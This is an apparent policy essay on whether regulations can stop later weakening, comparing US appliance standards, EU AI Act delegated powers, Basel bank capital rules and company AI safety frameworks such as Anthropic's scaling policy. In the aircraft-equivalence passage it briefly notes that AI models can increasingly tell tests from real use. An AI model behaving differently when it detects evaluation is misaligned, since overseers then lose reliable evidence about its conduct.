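Finally, the department can make the next improvement harder. In July 2026 it proposed to require that any new standard cut a product's energy use by 10% over 30 years, or else save a very large amount of energy nationally. Mauer (2026), in *DOE's Proposed Energy Savings Threshold Would Have Blocked $100 Billion*, argues that this would make standards much harder for a future administration to update. The Congressional Research Service found that an earlier, simpler threshold would have stopped 14 of 26 rulemakings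 between 2013 and 2017. Those 14 accounted for only 8% of the energy saved, so a threshold can spare an agency a lot of work while giving up little of the savings. An anti-backsliding clause has no effect on such thresholds, because it prevents rollback but not policy drift, in which a standard fails to improve as technology does.

Because federal law can override state law (preemption), a partial rollback can leave less protection than a complete one. If the department removed a standard entirely, states could regulate the product themselves, and New York, Vermont, Colorado and Hawaii have passed laws that adopt the federal standards as a backstop. If it removed only the newest standard and left an older, weaker one, federal law would still override the states, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *States Can Avert Utility Bill Hikes Federal Efficiency Standards Rollbacks*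 (2026). A federal AI law that overrides state laws could avoid this by letting states enforce any federal duty that an agency later relaxes.

### The AI Act's clauses

The EU AI Act also has anti-backsliding conditions, but they apply only to certain powers the Commission has over high-risk AI. The Commission exercises all of these powers through delegated acts.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
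|---|---|---|
| Article 7(1) | Add or modify a high-risk use in Annex III | The use is in an existing area and at least as risky as those already listed |
| Article 7(3) | Remove a high-risk use | It no longer poses any significant risk, and overall protection under EU law does not fall |
| Article 6(6) | Add or modify an exemption | "Concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk; overall protection does not fall |
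| Article 6(7) | Delete an exemption (required if the evidence supports it) | "Concrete and reliable evidence" that deletion is necessary to maintain protection |
| Article 2(13) | Limit duties for AI in certain regulated products | Another EU law protects at least as well, and overall protection does not fall |

The EU AI Act's *Amendments to Annex III* requires different evidence for adding a use to the list of high-risk uses than for removing one. A use that poses a significant risk, but a smaller one than other listed uses, therefore cannot be added if it is off the list or removed if it is on it. This discourages constant changes to the list, but a use that legislators left out in 2024 may stay out while an equally risky one stays in.

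Article 7(1) also leaves a gap, because it covers "adding or modifying" uses but its conditions suit additions. If the Commission rewrote the entry on screening job applicants to cover only the largest employers, the narrower use would still be in an existing area and as risky as before, so it would meet both conditions. The stricter test in Article 7(3) applies only to "removing" systems. A court might treat a drastic narrowing as a removal, but the drafters could have settled this by applying the stricter test to any change that reduces coverage.

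The EU AI Act's *Classification rules for high-risk AI systems* exempts some systems in Annex III from the high-risk duties on four grounds, such as performing a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people can never qualify. The rules on changing these grounds look strict. The Commission "is empowered" to add one but "shall" delete one if the evidence shows this is necessary, and Article 6(8) bars any change that lowers the overall level of protection.

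Evidence for a new exemption will be easier to find than evidence for deleting an old one. Companies have an incentive to show the Commission harmless systems that face heavy duties. Evidence against an exemption has to come from systems that are already exempt from most duties, including the duty to report serious incidents. Providers of these systems assess the risk themselves, keep the assessment on file and register the system. The 2026 amendment cut the information they must register, although authorities can still ask for the assessment.

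The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 2(13), the most demanding of these provisions. It concerns products such as medical devices, whose safety laws may already require some of what the AI Act requires. The Commission must compare each AI Act duty with its counterpart in those laws, and may limit a duty only "to the extent that" the other law protects at least as well. It must then check that overall protection does not fall. This is a sound way to simplify the rules, because a company can stop doing the same work twice without anyone losing a safeguard.

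It has three weaknesses, though. The other law must protect "health, safety or fundamental rights" equally well, and the "or" might let the Commission rely on a law that matches the AI Act on safety but does little about discrimination. The paragraph doesn't require the Commission to repeat the comparison if legislators later relax the other law. And the Commission must adopt its delegated acts by 2 August 2027, a year before the high-risk duties for these products apply, so it will have to compare the texts without experience of how either law works. If the 2026 amendment did postpone the power in Article 7 until December 2027, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's dates imply, the deadline for limiting duties also falls four months before the Commission can add any high-risk uses.

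Article 51(3) sets no such condition on changes to the compute threshold for general-purpose models, so it does not forbid a change that lowers protection. The Act thus places tighter limits on changing a list that includes software for sorting job applications than on changing the threshold that determines which of the most powerful models face the strictest duties.

### Protection without a unit of measurement

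The Second Circuit could compare SEER 12 with SEER 13 because both are numbers, but there is no unit for measuring the "overall level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights". The word "overall" could also let the Commission weaken one duty, strengthen another and declare the total unchanged.

EU labour law offers a discouraging precedent. A 1999 directive on fixed-term work forbids governments from using its implementation as grounds for reducing workers' "general level of protection". In *Angelidaki* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a change does not breach this clause if it affects only a limited category of workers or if other safeguards offset it. If judges read the AI Act in the same way, the Commission could remove a use from the high-risk list because it affects few people, even if it affects them severely.

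American mine safety law offers a better model. Since 1977 it has forbidden new standards that "reduce the protection afforded miners" by existing ones, a phrase no more measurable than the AI Act's. In 2018 the Mine Safety and Health Administration relaxed a rule on workplace inspections. The change let operators inspect an area as miners began work there, instead of beforehand, and no longer required them to record hazards that they fixed promptly. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit threw out the change and restored the earlier rule because the agency had not adequately explained how miners would be as safe as before. The judges did not need an overall safety score, because they compared specific duties and made the agency justify each difference. Courts do let the agency weigh gains in protection against losses, but it has to show its reasoning.

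EU judges could ask the Commission for the same kind of explanation if someone with the right to sue brought a case. A member state, the Parliament or the Council can challenge a delegated act within two months. Companies and individuals can sue directly only if the act directly concerns them, which campaign groups can seldom show. In 2016 the Commission let new diesel cars emit more nitrogen oxides in road tests than the law allowed, at first up to 2.1 times the limit. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to relax a limit that legislators had set. In 2022 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside because the cities had no right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the Commission had acted lawfully.

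Two additions would strengthen the AI Act's wording. First, legislators could require the Commission to publish, with each delegated act, a comparison of coverage, duties, timing, enforcement and evidence before and after the change, and to explain every reduction. Second, they could give someone outside the EU institutions a right to sue. Article 263 of the EU treaty limits who can go to the EU courts, so ordinary legislation could not simply copy the American rule. It could, however, let groups ask the Commission for a formal review and challenge its reply in court, as the EU already does for environmental decisions.

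No anti-backsliding clause of this kind binds the legislature that wrote it. None of the conditions above applied to EU legislators in 2026 when they postponed the high-risk duties and moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach. In the United States, the House passed a bill in February 2026 that would require any new appliance standard to save a minimum amount of energy, and Congress could also narrow the anti-backsliding clause itself. Such a clause can move the decision from an agency to elected legislators who have to vote on it in public, but this helps only if enough voters are paying attention.

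### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, argued in its *Amicus Brief in NRDC vs Spencer Abraham* that the Clinton administration had rushed SEER 13 through in its last days, with too little chance for consumers to comment. On the Second Circuit's reading, such a rule binds every later administration from the day it is published. This is an example of Romano's complaint that rules pile up and nobody can remove them. Even a careful rule can turn out badly, because the department has to estimate what people will buy and what energy will cost, and the clause doesn't let it loosen a standard after those estimates prove wrong. An agency that knows it can never loosen a standard may also choose a weaker one to begin with.

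Legal Planet defends such rules by arguing that a firm that cannot lobby for a lower standard has more reason to find a cheaper way to meet the current one. The SEER 13 standard for air conditioners seems to have succeeded, and the department later raised the minimum to 14 in the northern states and 15 in the south, starting in 2023. But air conditioners suit a one-way rule unusually well, because more efficiency is nearly always better and engineers keep making it cheaper.

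A clause that forbade any increase in the AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP could lower protection even if it were enforced exactly, because the threshold would cover more ordinary models each year and spread the AI Office's few inspectors more thinly. Revisions to an AI rule should instead be judged against the harm that lawmakers wanted to prevent. For example, a clause could forbid any revision that exempts a model able to give substantial help with a biological weapon, and leave the regulator free to change the threshold.

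Drafters can also borrow from existing clauses. A statute could give the regulator a single correction period of, say, 90 days after publication, which it could not extend. The regulator could then fix a rushed rule without the open-ended reconsideration that the court rejected in *Abraham*. An exception for new evidence, modeled on the Clean Water Act's, would let the regulator revise a rule when estimates prove wrong. The company or official seeking less protection should have to supply the evidence, and the scientific panel could check it.

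Equivalence tests help when a method becomes obsolete but the danger remains. American aviation officials can certify an aircraft that does not meet a particular requirement if other features give it an "equivalent level of safety". An AI regulator could let a developer replace a required test on the same terms. Equivalence is harder to judge for AI than for aircraft, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and there are no decades of accident records to compare. Where the regulator cannot yet tell whether a new test detects as much as the old one, it could require both for a year before dropping either, though developers would have to duplicate some work.

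## What the Basel bank rules show about revision under pressure

The Basel rules set how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. They contain no clause that prevents revisions from weakening them. Regulators have revised the rules repeatedly since 1988 while banks lobbied over the numbers. Some revisions raised protection and others lowered it.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the Basel bank rules. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set it up at the end of 1974 after the German bank Herstatt failed. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to its history of itself. Its standards have no legal force, but members agree to write them into national law as a minimum, and any country can set stricter rules.

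### The 8% ratio of 1988

A bank's capital is the money it does not have to pay back, mostly what shareholders put in and the profits it kept. A bank that has lent 100, using 92 of deposits and 8 of capital, can lose up to 8 and still repay its depositors. Shareholders often prefer less capital, because each share then earns more of the profit.

In the early 1980s, when Latin American countries were struggling to repay their debts, the Committee worried that the main international banks' capital ratios were falling as their risks grew. Its members also wanted to stop banks in lenient countries from gaining an advantage over those in strict ones. Competition between countries was one of the original reasons for a common rule, but is now a standard argument for relaxing that rule.

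The 1988 accord required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying the value of each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk and adding up the results. The 1988 percentages were 0% for a rich country's government bonds, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for loans to companies. A bank with $100 of each had risk-weighted assets of $150 and needed $12 of capital.

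The accord stopped the erosion. In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that the Group of Ten's international banks met the minimum. But every loan to a company had the same weight, so a bank could lend to shakier companies at higher interest without adding capital. It could also sell its safest loans and keep the riskiest. As banks learned to do this, protection fell through policy drift. Banks also complained that the crude categories favoured some types of loan over others, The Edge Singapore notes. Both problems were good reasons to make the weights finer.

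### Letting banks use their own models

The 1988 accord covered only the risk that borrowers fail to repay. In January 1996 the Committee added a capital charge for the risk of losses on trading in currencies, bonds, shares and commodities. It had proposed a standard formula in 1993, but banks objected that their own systems measured these risks better. The final version let a bank use its own internal model to calculate its risk, and therefore the capital it must hold, if its supervisor approved. The amendment increased protection because banks now had to hold capital against a risk the 1988 accord had left out. But it also let banks do the calculation themselves, even though a lower result would save them money.

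The models estimated value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. Banks had to multiply the result by at least three, and the multiplier rose towards four if actual losses exceeded the estimate too often. The part of the charge that covered risk specific to a single company's shares or bonds could not fall below half of what the standard formula gave. The Committee dropped that floor in September 1997, before the amendment had taken effect.

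In June 2004 Basel II extended the use of internal models to lending. A bank with approval could estimate how likely each borrower was to default and, in the advanced version, how much it would lose if that happened. A formula turned the estimates into a risk weight. The Committee wanted capital to follow risk more closely, and it wanted to reward banks that measured risk well. But a bank that lowered its estimates could hold less capital against the same loan. This created a conflict of interest, which AI companies also face when they judge their own models under their own safety frameworks.

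### The impact studies for Basel II

The Committee intended Basel II to leave total capital roughly unchanged. To test this, regulators asked banks to calculate their requirements under the draft rules. In the American study, which covered 26 banks in 2004 and 2005, minimum requirements would have fallen by 15.5% in total and by 26% or more at half the banks. Individual results ranged from a 47% fall to a 56% rise, and banks reported very different estimates for similar loans.

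American regulators responded by postponing the rules, limiting how far a bank's requirement could fall in each of three transition years, and keeping a simpler test of total borrowing. In 2006 they also proposed to revisit the rules if total requirements fell by more than 10%, but they dropped this provision from the final version in 2007 after large banks objected. The financial crisis began before any American bank had used the new credit models to set its capital.

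European countries went ahead, with temporary floors of their own. In June 2007 the British regulator approved the models of the mortgage lender Northern Rock, which cut the bank's risk-weighted assets by more than 40%. The new rule's first effect there was to let the fragile bank raise its interim dividend by 30% in July. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. Northern Rock failed because it could no longer borrow in the markets, so more capital might not have saved it.

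The study gave American regulators early warning of a rollback. They acted on it because they had a stated aim of keeping total capital unchanged and could judge the result against it. The 10% limit would have required them to act the next time too, which may be why banks fought it.

### Basel 2.5, Basel III and the leverage ratio

Banks entered the 2008 crisis with too much borrowing and too little cash, and investors stopped believing their reported capital ratios. Trading was a particular weakness, and Management Solutions' *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) describes it as materially undercapitalised before the crisis. Models based on a few calm years of prices had forecast small losses.

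The Committee's first revision, known as Basel 2.5, came in July 2009. Banks had to run their models again on data from a period of severe market stress and add the result to the ordinary one. They also had to hold capital against defaults and downgrades among the bonds they traded, and more capital against repackaged loans. The Committee estimated that these changes would more than triple the average bank's capital requirement for trading risk. Basel 2.5 raised protection quickly because it added charges on top of the existing models instead of replacing them.

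Basel III followed in December 2010. It raised the minimum for common equity, the best-quality capital, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. It added a 2.5% buffer, and a bank that dips into it must restrict payouts such as dividends. The largest banks face a surcharge, and banks must also meet the thirty-day liquidity coverage ratio.

Basel III also introduced an international leverage ratio, which compares capital with everything a bank owns or has committed to, ignoring risk. The minimum is 3%. Suppose a bank has 1,000 of assets and its models give them an average weight of 15%. Its risk-weighted assets are 150, so the 8% rule requires capital of 12. The leverage ratio requires 30, whatever the models show. With these two percentages, the leverage ratio is the stricter test whenever the average weight is below 37.5%. (In practice the two tests count slightly different kinds of capital.)

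The leverage ratio is crude because it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling company. A bank whose capital requirement is set by this ratio can therefore take more risk without needing more capital. But the ratio leaves little to argue about. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England compared about 100 large banks in 2012 and found that leverage before the crisis helped to predict which ones failed, while risk-weighted ratios did not. One crisis is a small sample, and a measure tends to work better before banks have an incentive to manage it. The best reason for keeping both a crude test and a precise one is that they fail in different ways.

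### How much the models differ

After the crisis the Committee checked internal models by asking banks to assess the same assets. In 2013 it published a test of trading models with 15 international banks. For lending, *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) used estimates from 32 banks. The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but disagreed about how risky they were. For outlier banks, these differences could raise or lower a capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points.

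The same study found that most of the variation in average risk weights came from real differences in what banks owned, as the rules intended. Honest analysts can also reach different estimates of losses on loans to borrowers such as governments and large banks, because these borrowers rarely default and banks have little data on them. Variation alone therefore does not prove that anyone manipulated a model, but it means that two banks with the same ratio may have quite different amounts of protection.

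The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, still runs such tests every year. *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers all 43 EU banks with approved trading models, which valued the same hypothetical portfolios. To measure disagreement, the EBA ranks the results, takes the figures a quarter of the way from the top and bottom, and divides the gap between them by their sum.

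| Measure | Average dispersion | Upper figure as a multiple of the lower |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 14% | 1.3 |
| Value at risk in a stressed period | 27% | 1.7 |
| Defaults and downgrades of traded bonds | 43% | 2.5 |
| Approximate capital requirement | 21% | 1.5 |

The last column is derived from the EBA's formula, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so the full range is wider. Dispersion in value at risk fell from 27% in the 2021 exercise to 14%, but the figure for defaults and downgrades was 43% in both. Stressed value at risk differed partly because banks may choose different stress periods, and the results were closer among banks that had used the same one. When the EBA recalculated value at risk with a single method from the daily profits and losses that banks submitted, the results still differed noticeably, so the choice of method explained only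 part of the disagreement.

The benchmarking gives national supervisors a list of outliers to question. The EBA reports that most of the differences had satisfactory explanations and that supervisors would follow up the rest.

### The output floor of 2017

According to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, the Committee had sought a balance between risk sensitivity, simplicity and comparability since 2011. In December 2017, the Committee kept internal models for many purposes but introduced an output floor, which limits how far those models can lower a bank's calculated risk. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models and again with the Committee's standard method. It then uses the model result or 72.5% of the standard result, whichever is higher.

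If the standard method gives risk-weighted assets of 100 and a bank's own models give 50, the floor raises the 50 to 72.5, so the bank needs capital of 5.8 at 8% instead of 4.0. If the models give 80, the floor has no effect and the bank needs 6.4. Models can therefore still cut a bank's requirement by up to 27.5%, which rewards better measurement while limiting how much the rules rely on the models.

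The number was a compromise. In 2016 the Committee had considered floors from 60% to 90%, and countries whose banks relied heavily on models, such as France and Germany, resisted a high one. The Committee's oversight body had also promised that the final package would not significantly raise capital requirements overall. That promise made agreement easier, but banks could cite it whenever a particular change proved expensive. The floor was to start at 50% in 2022 and reach its full level in 2027. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Committee moved both dates back a year.

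The floor applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets, so a bank can offset very low estimates for mortgages with higher ones elsewhere. The floor also depends on the standard method, so a country can lower it by reducing the standard weights, without changing the 72.5%. The EU did this when it adopted the package. Until the end of 2032, banks calculating the floor may use reduced weights for many companies without a credit rating and for some mortgages.

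### The American proposals of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 the three American bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) proposed to adopt the 2017 package and, in places, to go beyond the Basel text. The proposal would have raised common equity requirements by 16% for the holding companies it covered, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and by 19% for the biggest banks, according to Banking Dive.

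Banks campaigned hard against the proposed US capital rules. According to the law firm Debevoise (2026), two of the main criticisms were that the economic analysis was thin and that the regulators had ignored overlap with the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which already required capital for some of the same risks. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, described a softer version that would raise capital requirements by about 9%. The regulators never formally proposed that version.

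On 19 March 2026, with Michelle Bowman in Barr's former post, the regulators withdrew the 2023 plan and proposed three new rules. The Fed's board approved the proposals by six votes to one, with Barr dissenting. The rules were still not final on 1 December, when Schroeder (2026, *Bowman*) reported that Bowman expected the Fed to vote on the final versions that month.

The effect on the largest banks depends on which changes are counted. In their March estimates, which Debevoise reproduces, the regulators add the changes one at a time for the nine largest bank holding companies.

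| Change | Status in early December 2026 | Cumulative effect on required common equity |
|---|---|---|
| New Basel calculation | Proposed | +1.4% |
| Smaller surcharge for the biggest banks | Proposed | −2.4% |
| Revised stress tests | Final since 30 September | −4.8% |

On its own, the Basel rule would slightly tighten US requirements. The rollback comes from the other two changes and from an easing of the leverage ratio that took effect in April 2026. Barr (2026) calculated in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* that, with the leverage change included, the eight biggest banks would need 6%, or $60 billion, less tier 1 capital, a slightly broader category than common equity. Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis* (2026), a commentary by three academics, puts the cut in common equity for the largest banks at nearly $88 billion, about twice the $42 billion that the regulators' tables imply.

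The proposal goes further than Basel in limiting internal models for lending. It replaces the models for credit risk and for operational risk (losses from fraud, errors and the like) with standard weights, so an output floor would have no effect there. Bowman defended this in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (Bowman, 2026) as the largest departure from the Basel text, and said it raises charges for American banks compared with foreign ones. The proposal still relies on banks' own judgement, but less. A loan to a company counts at 65% if the bank's internal ratings class the company as investment grade, which Debevoise sees as a way to reuse the rating systems that banks built for the old models.

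Banks can still use models for trading risk, and the proposal sets no floor on the resulting capital requirement. In at least some circumstances, it caps the requirement at the standard method's result. The table compares each country's rule as if it applied to trading risk alone and the standard method gave a requirement of 100.

| Bank's model gives | Basel floor gives | American cap gives |
|---|---|---|
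| 50 | 72.5 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 130 | 130 | 100 |

With a cap and no floor, an error in the model can only lower the requirement. The cap has a rationale, because a bank whose model gave a higher figure than the standard method could stop using the model. That doesn't justify removing the floor. The sums are limited, since trading risk accounts for about 7% of the largest banks' risk-weighted assets under the proposal, but other countries with larger gaps between models and the standard method may copy the decision.

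The proposal would also end a stronger American safeguard. Under the Collins Amendment, a provision of Dodd-Frank, the largest banks have had to calculate their capital ratios with both models and a standard method and meet the stricter requirement. This works like an output floor of 100%. The new rule would require only one calculation, and Barr argued that requiring both also ensured that the regulators complied with the amendment.

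### The regulators' case and the critics' case

Bowman accepted that the reforms after 2008 were necessary, but argued that regulators had set requirements too high for low-risk activities such as mortgages and business loans. She said this restricted credit and pushed lending to less regulated companies without making banks much safer. She also pointed out that Basel allows for national differences. For example, American law forbids regulators from using outside credit ratings to set risk weights, so they had to find another way to distinguish safer companies.

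The regulators' case is strongest on outdated numbers. Bowman told Congress in December that some dollar thresholds have not changed for four decades, so growth and inflation push banks over them that are no riskier than before. The surcharge on the biggest banks also tightens by itself, because it depends on a score that rises as the economy grows. In a statement that the Federal Reserve (2026) published, one governor called the resulting requirements excessively strict and supported linking the score to economic output. The proposal would adjust the score for economic output each year, and would also cut its coefficients once by a factor of 1.2 to make up for past growth.

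The choice of base year matters more than the index. The regulators used 2019 as the base year for the one-time cut. According to Debevoise, using 2015, when the Fed calibrated the rule, would have cut the coefficients by 40%. Barr objected to the regulators basing the cut on the gap between two scoring methods. He argued that the methods measure risk differently by design, so a gap between them is no reason to lower the stricter one. Indexing the rule from the start would have avoided most of this dispute.

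A second change to the surcharge shows how a revision can restore an intended number and still lower protection. The Fed originally intended short-term wholesale funding, which is borrowing from financial markets that can disappear within days, to make up 20% of the biggest banks' scores. It made up about 30%, so the proposal reduces its weight to bring the share back to 20%. Barr replied that the share was higher because the banks relied on this funding more than the Fed had expected. Their reliance grew from about 30% of risk-weighted assets in 2016 to 40% in 2024. The Fed included this funding in the scores because it can cause runs, so reducing its weight weakens the protection the Fed intended.

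Barr counted more than 20 material departures from Basel that made the rules weaker. He conceded that each might be defensible alone, but thought that together they would weaken the system and could start a "race to the bottom" among countries. Money and Banking adds that the regulators assumed banks would not change their behaviour, and expects banks to pay the savings out to shareholders and shift towards assets with low risk weights. The largest American banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026.

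They also dispute the claims about lending and competition. Banks' share of credit rose between 2011 and 2016, while Basel III was raising capital requirements, and American banks have earned higher returns than European ones for over a decade. This evidence weakens the claim that capital rules cripple lending but doesn't settle it, because the American economy also grew faster and lending might have grown more under lower requirements.

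Their most useful criticism is that each change relied on a safeguard that another change then weakened. When regulators eased the leverage ratio for the largest banks in November 2025, they argued that the risk-based rules would still constrain those banks. Four months later they proposed to lower the risk-based requirements. The academics estimate that the easing took the leverage requirement from 5% to about 3.9% on average, and that the new proposals would bring it to 3.7%. There was a reasonable argument for the easing, because the leverage requirement had grown to 99% of the size of the risk-based one and a backstop should not usually be the binding test.

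The package does tighten some rules. Banks with roughly $100 billion to $700 billion in assets would have to count unrealised losses on bonds they might sell, which Silicon Valley Bank did not have to do. Barr supported this change. Bonds a bank intends to hold to maturity would remain exempt.

### Delays in Europe and the limits of peer review

The 2017 package has no single starting date in practice. The Basel Committee's new trading-risk rules were originally due in 2019. After two postponements, its *Standardised approach* text took effect on 1 January 2023, but only for countries that had adopted it.

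The EU applied most of the package from January 2025, with an output floor that starts at 50% and reaches 72.5% in 2030. The Commission used delegated acts to postpone the trading rules twice, first to January 2026 and then to January 2027. Legislators had allowed it to delay them by up to two years if other countries fell behind. The Commission said that EU banks would otherwise compete on unequal terms with American ones.

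The Bank of England postponed its start date three times, from January 2025 to January 2027, most recently to wait for clarity about American plans. It delayed the rules on internal models for trading until 2028. Canada had already raised its output floor to 67.5% when its regulator froze further increases in February 2025. These delays may prove harmless if the United States adopts something close to Basel, but a final American rule without an output floor would give other regulators a new reason to wait or to copy it.

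The Committee's main tool against such departures is peer review. Since 2012, teams drawn from its members have compared each country's rules with the Basel text and published the significant deviations. All members went through a first round by 2016, and many changed their draft rules during the review. Peer review works best when a deviation is an oversight or the country wants a clean report.

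The Basel Committee's peer review has done much less about deliberate choices by large members. In December 2014 the reviewers gave the EU the second-lowest of four grades, "materially non-compliant", partly because EU law exempted derivatives with many corporate customers from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption. The Committee cannot fine a member or suspend its banks, and reviewers whose own countries deviate from the rules have little reason to press hard.

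When countries postpone the new rules, they also delay evidence about whether the rules work. The Basel Committee checks whether banks in different countries calculate their ratios consistently, but according to its *RCAP Thematic assessments* page, it cannot do this for risk-weighted assets until members have fully implemented the rules.

### Building the same safeguards into AI rules

In an AI rule, a developer's own assessment of its model corresponds to a bank's internal model, and the output floor corresponds to a set of duties that apply even when the assessment is favourable. For example, a provider that persuades the Commission that its model presents no systemic risk under Article 51 might be exempt from outside evaluation but still have to notify the AI Office of new versions and report serious incidents. Because a favourable assessment would still reduce the developer's duties,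 the developer would have a reason to do the assessment well.

A compute threshold can serve as a backstop in AI rules, as the leverage ratio does in the Basel rules. It is a poor measure of danger, but companies can't easily dispute it, which is a reason to keep it even if tests of dangerous capabilities become the main trigger. Unlike a 3% leverage ratio, though, a compute threshold changes in meaning from one decade to the next, so it needs its own schedule of updates. Otherwise it will be out of date when the main test fails.

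A statute should also stop regulators from citing one safeguard to justify weakening another, then citing the weakened one to justify weakening the first. It could require any proposal to loosen a test to name the other safeguards that justify the change, and bar the regulator from loosening those for, say, three years. This would sometimes delay a sensible correction, so legislators should be able to override the bar.

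An impact study for an AI threshold would be easier than one for Basel II in one respect, because there are far fewer frontier models than bank loans. Before changing the threshold, the regulator could publish a list of the models that the rule would start or stop covering and the duties that would lapse. It should include the effects of other recent changes to the same rule, as the American regulators did in 2026, and state beforehand what result would make it reconsider.

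The regulator should calculate the cost of a stricter rule itself where it can, because companies may exaggerate that cost or lack the data to estimate it. *Basel FRTB capital impact study confused by outliers* describes a Basel study of the trading rules in which the Committee judged three large banks' assumptions "overly conservative". One of them forecast a 531% rise in its capital requirement for trading risk. AI developers' estimates of compliance costs need the same scrutiny.

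The bank exercises suggest a cheap way to check AI developers. Every year, a regulator could ask several companies and independent evaluators to test the same model for a dangerous capability, each using its own methods, and publish how far the results differ. Wide disagreement would show that a threshold based on those tests isn't ready to carry legal duties. Agreement would prove less, since every tester could miss the same ability, just as bank models before 2008 largely agreed that certain repackaged mortgages were safe.

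## Relying on safety frameworks that companies write and revise

Several AI laws require a company to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let the company choose what the framework promises and revise those promises later. The company therefore both assesses its own risk and decides what that risk requires. A bank that uses an internal model also calculates its own risk, but regulators decide how much capital that risk requires. The approach in these AI laws grew out of voluntary practice. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

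### What the law requires when a framework changes

SB 53 and the RAISE Act put nearly identical duties on frontier developers that earn more than $500 million a year. In the EU, the duties come from the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary code of practice.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
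| Regular review | Every year | Every year | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if the company has reason to doubt the framework |
| After a change | New version and a justification within 30 days, if the change is "material" | New version and a justification, if the change is "material" | Changelog with reasons for any update |
| Regulator's access | Published version; the company keeps the full text for five years | Published version; a new state office can make rules | Full text within five business days |
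| Regulator's approval | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the thresholds a developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it then applies, and the circumstances in which it updates the framework. The developer need not warn anyone before a revision, so it can release a model under a looser framework up to 30 days before the public sees the new wording. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define "material modification", so the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change needs explaining.

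California's Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. The August 2025 draft of the law examined in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) also had a section on independent audits, which the enacted law lacks. Even a large penalty would have a limited effect on revisions, because a developer that expects to break a promise can amend the framework first.

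New York followed California closely. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk describes the act's framework duties in almost the same words as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The cut weakened enforcement nine months before the law applies, although Hochul had made clear that the first text would not last. Unlike California, New York gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might use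 that power to say which changes count as material.

The EU code gives the regulator more information about companies' safety frameworks than it gives the public. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of every update. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Frameworks must also name the people who oversee, own, monitor and independently check risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The AI Office can therefore notice if a revision removes the person responsible for independent checks. A company can avoid these duties by declining to sign, as Meta did in July 2025,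 but it must then show the Commission in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

A company can also keep its best-known promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the policy is voluntary and that the company handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. SB 53's duties to follow a framework and justify changes to it may therefore not apply to promises that appear only in the voluntary policy. The law's ban on misleading statements is broader, covering what a developer says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

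### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had replaced it eight times by July 2026. It keeps old versions online, with marked-up comparisons for most of them, so outsiders can check each change. The last column below is a judgement about protection that sometimes differs from the company's description.

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
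|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longest gap between full evaluations rises from three months to six; fixed safety buffer dropped; threshold for AI that speeds up AI research added | Frequent tests crowded out good ones; nobody could yet calculate a precise buffer | Mostly loosened, with wider coverage |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels | Mixed |
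| 2.2, May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from a security standard | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger | Loosened |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to stop without adequate safeguards replaced by plans and recommendations; regular Risk Reports added | One company cannot control the risk from all of them | Duties loosened, evidence tightened |
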